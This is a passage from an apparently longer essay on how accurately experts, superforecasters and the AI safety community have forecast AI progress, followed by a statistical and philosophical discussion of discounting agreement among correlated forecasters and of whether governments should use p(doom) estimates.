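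Across all 38 questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That could not have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes. However, individual participants did no better than a formula that just extended the existing trend. (The formula had an advantage, because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.)

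*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes earlier contests in which forecasters also expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. In those contests, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters, the reverse of the tournament's result. Neither group is reliably more accurate than the other on AI, but both have usually underestimated how fast it would progress.

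### Eighteen months of surprises

The same thing happened in 2025 and 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares recent outcomes with forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public, company leaders and Todd. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark.

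| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
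| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, while the other groups expected slower progress than occurred. Todd suggests that a listener would have done quite well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Their financial interest in optimism evidently did not make their near-term forecasts less accurate than everyone else's, though it is still a good reason to check them.

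Todd gives two reasons why he forecast slower progress than occurred. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, people easily underestimate exponential growth. If a model scores 2% on a benchmark and its successor scores 4%, many people would guess 6% next. But if the score is doubling, the next four results will be 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and a benchmark that looked nearly impossible will soon be close to solved. Scores can also jump, as they did on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The best models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December.

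Forecasters can make both mistakes independently, so a shared error does not by itself show groupthink. If they each expect a score that keeps doubling to rise in a straight line, they will all guess too low, even without any pressure to conform.

In a survey reported in February 2026, superforecasters gave an earlier date than any other group for when AI would beat the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Their median forecast was 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses this result and disputes the institute's summary of the survey. By July, AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Superforecasters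 know more about forecasting than about programming or mathematics, so unfamiliarity with the tasks may partly explain why they expected slower progress in other areas than actually occurred.

### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

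The later survey gave a slightly later date than the previous edition, from 2023, even though researchers had more experience with AI by then. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 edition had put the same milestone 27 years away, in about 2050.

A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought a solution by 2026 possible. If they thought a solution equally likely in each year that the problem remained open, they would have given about a 4% chance to one within 21 months. On this simple assumption, a careful forecaster should be this surprised about once in 25 questions. A single miss like that proves little, but it matters more because other forecasts missed in the same direction.

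Experts on the institute's panel did somewhat better in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median as a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Under the same assumption, that implies about 7% by September 2026. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

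Hardly anyone on either side of the debate foresaw the result. Todd, who expects AGI fairly soon, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One of Cotra's forecasts was that, by the end of 2026, AI probably still could not write a mathematics paper from scratch that a top journal or conference would accept. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a later review of these forecasts published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports first judging that this one had clearly failed, and then that the case was more ambiguous.

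In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical academics would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. Aaronson complains that after each such event, some people now deny that they ever doubted it would happen and name a new one that would change their minds. Nobody wrote the old test down as a formal forecast, and memory is a poor record of what other people believed. Still, numerical forecasts have an advantage here, because forecasters can't quietly revise them afterwards.

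### How the community has scored

The AI forecasting community's accuracy has to be judged separately from that of outsiders. The best check on people with the community's views is a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025 around the start of that year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

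| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
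| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people, whom critics accuse of groupthink, did much better than the institute's panel on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Months later, and with more evidence, most panellists still expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026. This comparison covers only one benchmark, but it is unusually direct.

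The forecasters shared some errors. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. A close-knit group of worried people might be expected to make the second error, since people whose friends constantly talk about AI may assume that the rest of the country soon will too. But not all their errors leaned towards alarm. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did.

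Cotra came third in the contest despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicting revenue of about $17 billion, which was close to the median forecast and far below the outcome. The survey itself probably caused part of the shared error on revenue. The organisers gave everyone a starting figure of about $4.7 billion, some of it out of date, and many people seem to have multiplied that by two or three. Tripling a better starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion, so the forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew almost fivefold.

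### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because its scenario includes dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. They estimated in February 2026 that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

Progress lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario most visibly on software benchmarks. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months late. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. For example, it described AI companies advertising agents as personal assistants that could order a meal,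 and few people using them, which is roughly what happened.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own predictions, averaged within categories and got 58–66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse guide and led with the lower number. The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which curve is used. Progress ran at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the curve in their original graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 when measured against a central path from the model they had meant to draw.

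At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Some delay was always likely, because 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and their median was later.

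Events then seemed to catch up with the scenario. The estimate had risen to about 75% by July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. By then revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project next erred by forecasting progress that was too slow. According to Lifland and colleagues, the speedup from AI that METR's report implied in November was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and even their most aggressive August forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. In February, they had judged AI's contribution to AI research to be behind the scenario. They tried changing both the numbers and the structure of their model to find the fault, but reached no firm conclusion.

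However, this miss was measured against an estimate that may be wrong. METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, the August model did nothing unusual.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their median forecast for an Automated Coder earlier twice that year. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to November 2027, and Lifland's from early 2032 to January 2030. A third move in the same direction followed in November. Forecasters who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that even forecasters with very short timelines were reacting too slowly.

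### When the scorer picks the questions

People sympathetic to the community produced most of these grades. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours. The results could lean one way even if everyone graded honestly, because whoever chooses the questions decides which successes can count.

About half of the AI Digest survey was about benchmarks related to AI research, because it was meant to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. Companies train models to do well on such benchmarks. Someone who expects AI to be slow to change hospitals, courts or building sites might have asked about those instead, and the same respondents might have scored worse.

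The record looks very different depending on which forecasts are graded. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents, each by a date that had passed.

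This seems like weak evidence against Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Bold predictions attract more attention and are more likely to fail, so a list of the most prominent predictions will contain many failures. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd measures how late it was. Finally, five predictions are too few to support a percentage.

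Praise for past successes has a similar weakness. Williams argues that the forecasting record favours the community on capabilities, partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. The scenario has held up, but that is also why readers in 2026 know about it. If fifty people had written scenarios in 2021, one would probably look good by now, and few people would remember the other forty-nine. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

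These biases don't explain away the main finding. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions in 2022 and had superforecasters and experts answer the same ones. AI Impacts asked about Millennium problems well before OpenAI published a solution to one. In both cases the organisers set the question before the result was known, and the outsiders predicted slower progress than occurred.

Among forecasters with no ties to AI safety, thousands of researchers and most superforecasters shared a large error of their own about recent capabilities. The gap between these outsiders' timelines and the community's therefore doesn't simply measure the community's bias. Moving a community forecast towards the outsiders' median to remove groupthink may make it less accurate.

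### What near-term success can validate

The outcome of a forecast is evidence for one view over another only where the two views predict different things. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks without expecting short timelines. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about the distance to human-level AI. High scores on FrontierMath are therefore little evidence for Lifland's view over Erdil's, because Erdil's view doesn't depend on models doing badly on it.

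In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey supports the claim that this community understands benchmarks, but it does not settle its members' disagreement about when human-level machines will arrive.

People who predicted that progress would stall do worse on the same test, because they made a different prediction and it failed. Kapoor and colleagues are in a stronger position because they predicted slow effects, not slow progress in capabilities.

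So far, almost all forecasters have similar records on those wider effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. Someone who expects an economic explosion in 2030 and someone who never expects one could both have made that forecast. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. AI revenue, however, has grown faster than either side expected. High sales don't show that AI can replace a whole occupation, let alone that it will soon design its own successors without help.

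Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to test. Suppose one person gives AI a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years, spread evenly over the period, and another gives it almost no chance. The first person would give a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, and the second nearly 100%, so five safe years would only slightly favour the second person's view. Similarly, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, it will be almost no evidence about whether 0.5% was too high.

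Researchers hoped to judge forecasts of long-run risk by checking whether people who are accurate in the short run give higher or lower estimates. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters are more trustworthy.

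The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, it would be another serious miss for both groups, especially the superforecasters. It would not settle the argument about extinction, because the typical superforecaster thought extinction very unlikely even if AGI arrived.

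## How much to discount agreement among dependent forecasters

AI forecasters have often made the same mistakes at the same time, so agreement among twenty of them is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent forecasters. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent forecasters such a group is equivalent to, and the number is surprisingly small.

### What twenty forecasts are worth

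Suppose twenty people forecast the year AGI will arrive, and each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation, s) of five years. Part of each error may be common to everyone, perhaps because they all trust a benchmark that makes AI look more capable than it is. The rest is specific to each forecaster. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors, r, is the share of the variance, s², that comes from the common part. It ranges from 0, when the errors have no common part, to 1, when everyone makes the same error.

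Averaging the forecasts shrinks the private errors, because some people will be too early for reasons of their own and others too late. With n forecasters, the private variance falls from s²(1 − r) to s²(1 − r)/n. The common error is the same in every forecast, so averaging does nothing to it, and its variance stays at s²r. Adding the two gives:

Variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If r is 0.6, this comes to 25 × 0.62, or 15.5, so the average has a typical error of √15.5, or about 3.9 years. If the forecasters were independent, the typical error would be only 1.1 years.

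The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters would be as informative as the group. An average of m independent forecasts has a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the group's variance and solving for m gives:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

The twenty forecasters in the example are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

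The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) shows that it is essentially equivalent to one Robin Hogarth published in 1978. Hogarth studied how many experts a decision-maker should consult, and found that adding an expert who thinks differently from the group can be better than adding the one with the best individual record.

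For example, suppose a forecaster with a typical error of five years averages their date with that of an equally accurate colleague, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average has a typical error of 4.7 years. If the forecaster instead chose an outsider with a typical error of seven years whose errors were uncorrelated with their own, the average would have a typical error of 4.3 years. So an economist who is worse at forecasting AI could still improve an AI forecaster's estimate. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because outsiders and the community have both tended to underestimate recent progress.

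### Counting one report twice

Double counting also distorts answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027. The reader then sees a report that is twice as likely to appear if the prediction is true as if it is false, so the odds double. Ten such reports, if independent, would raise the odds to 1,024 to 9, or 99%.

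But if the ten reports only repeat two original investigations, the odds should double only twice, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. Someone who counts reports instead of investigations will become almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

### Which way to move

Discounting for dependence moves each reader's estimate back towards the date they would have expected without the forecasters, because dependence doesn't show whether the forecasters' date is too early or too late. Suppose twenty forecasters give an average date of 2032 for AGI, and a reader would otherwise have expected it in 2050, with a typical error of ten years. The reader's combined estimate is 2032 if they treat the forecasters as independent, and 2034 if they assume a correlation of 0.6. The discount moves the date by only about two years, but it more than triples the uncertainty, from 1.1 years to 3.7. A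 reader who would otherwise have expected AGI in 2028 would end up with a date slightly earlier than 2032 after applying the same discount.

Selection, by contrast, can move the centre of a group's forecasts a long way in a known direction. Suppose people's estimates of the time until AGI follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10. (This is a simplification, since it implies that a few people think AGI has already arrived.) If only those who expect AGI in under 15 years join the forecasting community, 31% of the population joins, and their average estimate is about 8.6 years.

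The members also look more certain than the population as a whole, because the standard deviation of their estimates is only about five years. A survey of a thousand members would give almost the same average as a survey of fifty.

If joining depended only on temperament, it would be right to correct for this by changing the estimate from 8.6 years back to 20. But some people join because they have studied the evidence and found it convincing, so the members' average contains information that the population's average lacks. The outsiders' poor record on recent AI progress is a reason to think that at least some of the difference between the averages comes from knowledge.

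### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends on someone else's can ever add evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson choosing between two rival experts should side with the one whom more experts support. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard from the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers.

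Goldman argues that a follower's agreement with a leader adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Suppose a colleague accepts 80% of a famous forecaster's claims, true and false alike. The colleague sometimes disagrees, but because they are equally likely to accept a true claim and a false one, their agreement doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the colleague instead accepted 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones, their agreement would double the odds.

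A second opinion can add evidence even if the person learned it from the first expert, as long as they looked for objections and would have changed their mind if they had found a good one. Tadepalli tried to check METR's November report in this way, and the attempt eventually led Tadepalli to resist the rush to shorter timelines.

Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not tell a layperson to believe the creationists, partly on the assumption that they depend more on their opinion leaders.

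*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects the general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. It argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey also rejected the principle in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) sets out Lackey's argument and replies to it, using the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer.

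Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. Either would make his agreement some evidence that she is right. If he copied her without thinking, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey says this is because he was being irrational, so we don't need a special principle about dependence to explain it.

Barnett imagines a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge whether a chicken is male or female by its strut, while Dawn judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and Dawn says "female", an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions count as one opinion even if they each discovered the strut method separately. Forecasters who extend the same METR graph in the same way are in a similar position, even if they have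 never spoken.

On Barnett's account, a second opinion is completely dependent on the first if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. How much Chad's agreement adds therefore depends on how likely he was to disagree. Suppose Beth is right five times in six:

| How Chad reached the same answer as Beth | Chance that the answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| Copied it blindly | 83% |
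| Copied it after a check that catches half of Beth's mistakes | 91% |
| Worked it out alone and is as reliable as Beth | 96% |

Much of the dispute between Lackey and Barnett seems to be about the word "dependent". Chad, the careful copier whom Lackey defends, could have disagreed with Beth, so Barnett would call his opinion only partly dependent. If a forecaster adopted someone else's date after seriously checking it, both would advise counting the agreement as some evidence, but less than a separate forecast.

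Barnett also shows that a very reliable opinion can add nothing. Suppose Dawn asks three friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the majority's. She may well be more accurate than any of them, but anyone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, someone who averages all the published AI timelines may be the best single person to consult, but a reader who has already seen those timelines should not count the average as another forecast.

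### Shared evidence and shared error

Two doctors may give a patient the same diagnosis because they used the same test results, trained in the same way or talked to each other. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, use this example to show that the patient can't tell from a correlation alone which of these happened. The cause matters because it determines which mistakes the agreement protects against. If the doctors read the same blood test separately, their agreement makes a misreading less likely, but neither would notice if the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples.

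The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's time-horizon data was like the second doctor's reading.

The r in the formula measures the correlation between forecasters' errors, so agreement alone doesn't make it high. A lower r also doesn't always make the average forecast more accurate. Suppose twenty forecasters stop using METR's measurements, and the correlation between their errors falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but each forecaster's typical error rises from 5 years to 12. The typical error of their average would then rise from 3.9 years to 5.9.

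Repeated results from one source can also be useful if people doubt that the source works at all. Several similar readings in a row make it less likely that a thermometer is broken and giving random readings, though they could all be two degrees too high. METR's time horizon has risen fairly steadily over several years, which suggests that it measures something real, but the steady rise doesn't show how useful it is for predicting when AI will be able to replace researchers.

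Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence, but seem better at judging the effect of a shared background. If this is also true of people who read AI forecasts, they will more readily discount agreement among forecasters who all live in Berkeley than among forecasters who all use one dataset, although the dataset may matter more.

In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, agreement among experts depends most on how strongly the pieces of information available to them are correlated with one another. One AI forecaster may give more weight to benchmarks and another to company revenue, but if both measures are rising quickly, the forecasters will still give similar dates. Random carelessness makes experts agree less, so a group whose forecasts are weakly correlated isn't necessarily a good one.

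### Whether anyone can measure the correlation

Nobody appears to have measured r for forecasts of AI timelines. It can't be estimated from the spread of the forecasts alone, because the spread reflects only the private errors. Forecasts with a standard deviation of about three years could come from independent forecasters with a typical error of three years, or from forecasters with a typical error of ten years whose errors have a correlation of 0.91. With twenty forecasters, the average would have a typical error of 0.7 years in the first case and 9.6 years in the second. A reader who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy could therefore underestimate the error of the average by a factor of more than ten.

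Researchers could estimate r from answered questions by checking how often the same people were too high or too low together. They would need many unrelated questions, which are scarce in AI. Even a good estimate might not apply to AGI forecasts, because forecasters might make independent errors about next year's benchmark scores but all be wrong in the same way about what those scores mean for the 2030s.

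Other fields provide a rough guide. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to estimate how many advertising pages it had sold each year. The average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76–0.79 in medicine, 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting.

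These figures may be higher than the correlation the formula requires, because accurate people agree simply by being right. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. But many AI forecasters share data, discuss their drafts and read each other's work, so a correlation near zero would be surprising.

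The table covers a wide range of correlations. It is illustrative and assumes that each forecaster has a typical error of five years.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number: 20 forecasters | Effective number: 200 forecasters | Typical error of the average of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 1.1 years |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.4 years |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 years |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 years |
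| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 years |

Even a low correlation r between forecasters removes most of the evidential value of their agreement. A correlation of only 0.2 makes twenty forecasters worth about four independent ones, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only about half a year to the typical error. Readers therefore don't need to know r precisely to see that they should discount the agreement heavily. They do need to know whether r is close to zero, since *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to how dependent the individual forecasts are.

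The same formula gives a rough idea of how much weight to give the five leading forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026. With a correlation of 0.4, they would count as about 1.9 independent forecasters, and with 0.8, about 1.2. They would still count as more than one because each could have read METR's report and decided that it changed nothing.

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, and neither is true of a real community. A fuller model would represent who influenced whom. But Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks, the standard tool for this, can't in their present form handle groups whose members all talk to one another. The discount for AI forecasters therefore probably can't yet be calculated precisely.

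### Whether governments should use the numbers

Some critics would give estimates of catastrophe almost no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to them, and that nobody can justify any particular p(doom).

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there has never been an event like extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has seen one, because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size. There is no comparable theory for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who give a p(doom) are guessing.

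Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second hugely exaggerates every very rare danger, yet they calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better. This is a strong argument against trusting the difference between 1% and one in a million. It is less relevant to someone who gives 50%, because a habit of giving 50% to rare events would quickly ruin their score. But if they exaggerated only the risk from AI, their record on other subjects wouldn't reveal it.

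Averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they share, just as it doesn't reduce the common error in the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the bias to be upward, partly because of selection. They also say that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community, and they warn that the medians published after the persuasion tournament could anchor everyone's later estimates. They think the risk of groupthink is greater when there is less evidence.

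Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects, which people can check. They would rather governments use superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk than AI experts', if governments must use any, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. Later results have counted against that advice, at least for AI capabilities, where the tournament's experts were more accurate than its superforecasters.

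Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a cautious government should also want policies that work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts.

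In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defended the use of probabilities, partly because they let people keep track of who has been right. Keeping track works well for forecasts of AI progress but can't help much with forecasts of extinction.

Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, was more sympathetic to the essay than most people who share that worry. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even though some are true. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra says scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. But the rules also protect people. Cotra thinks governments that relied less on established science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

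Cotra nevertheless thinks that these rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, the AI tools of early that year seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. Cotra still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards, because AI's rapid progress also gives scientists a lot to study.

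Cotra agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but they disagree about whether it is safe to wait for better ones. A more precise estimate of the dependence between forecasters would not settle that disagreement. In the earlier example, removing the repeated reports cut the probability from 99% to 31%. If the event were a catastrophe, 31% would still be far higher than the risk of fire that leads people to insure their homes. A sceptic who shows that eight reports were copies still has to dispute the two original investigations or the starting estimate of 10%.

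In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A policymaker who hears only a p(doom) of 25% can't tell whether the expert has a lot of evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, or almost no evidence either way.

Lohn also combines experts' estimates differently when they have read the same articles. In one example, after adjustment for each expert's reliability, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe is 4.5% according to one expert and 6% according to the other. If they worked independently, the combined strength is 7.8%, because each adds something new. If they relied on the same articles, it is 5.2%, between the two original numbers. These methods still depend on experts' guesses, as Lohn acknowledges, and different ways of combining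 the answers can give quite different results.

### Remedies

If forecasters published an independent impression alongside their final forecast, readers could see how much of the agreement comes from deference. The final forecast will often be more accurate, so a reader who consults only one forecaster should use it, but a reader combining twenty forecasters should use the independent impressions to avoid counting the most popular opinion twenty times. People can't always separate the two, and a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* warned that they "bleed into each other over time". Independent impressions also can't remove an error in data that everybody uses.

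When forecasters name their sources, readers can find such errors. They can see that ten reports rest on two investigations and count them accordingly. Clarke's suggested wording is easy to use even for people with no view of their own, who can say so and add that they don't know whom to trust. But this approach requires people to cooperate, and another commenter on the post had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to without getting answers.

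Once readers know which sources forecasters rely on, they can group the forecasters into clusters by source, average the forecasts within each cluster, and then average the clusters. Suppose fourteen forecasters who rely on the same data give an average date of 2030, three who rely on a second source average 2040, and three who rely on a third average 2050. A simple average of all twenty gives about 2035, while an average of the three clusters gives 2040. If each forecaster has a typical error of five years, and errors have a correlation of 0.8 within clusters and 0.2 between them, weighting the clusters equally reduces the typical error of the combined forecast from 3.6 years to 3.2.

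The improvement in accuracy is modest, but the date moves by more than five years, so the forecast depends heavily on who defines the clusters. A critic could divide the sceptics into five small schools and put everyone with short timelines into one. Clusters based on data and methods would be easier to defend than clusters based on friendships, because people can check which measurements a forecast uses. The clusters also need a minimum standard of reliability. Otherwise, three people with no relevant expertise would have as much influence as fourteen engineers, because their errors are probably largely independent of the engineers' errors.

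None of these remedies corrects for selection. If only people who expect AGI within 15 years join a community, no weighting of its members can produce an average above 15 years. Researchers would have to survey people who never joined, and then work out how much of the difference between the two groups' forecasts comes from what the members know.
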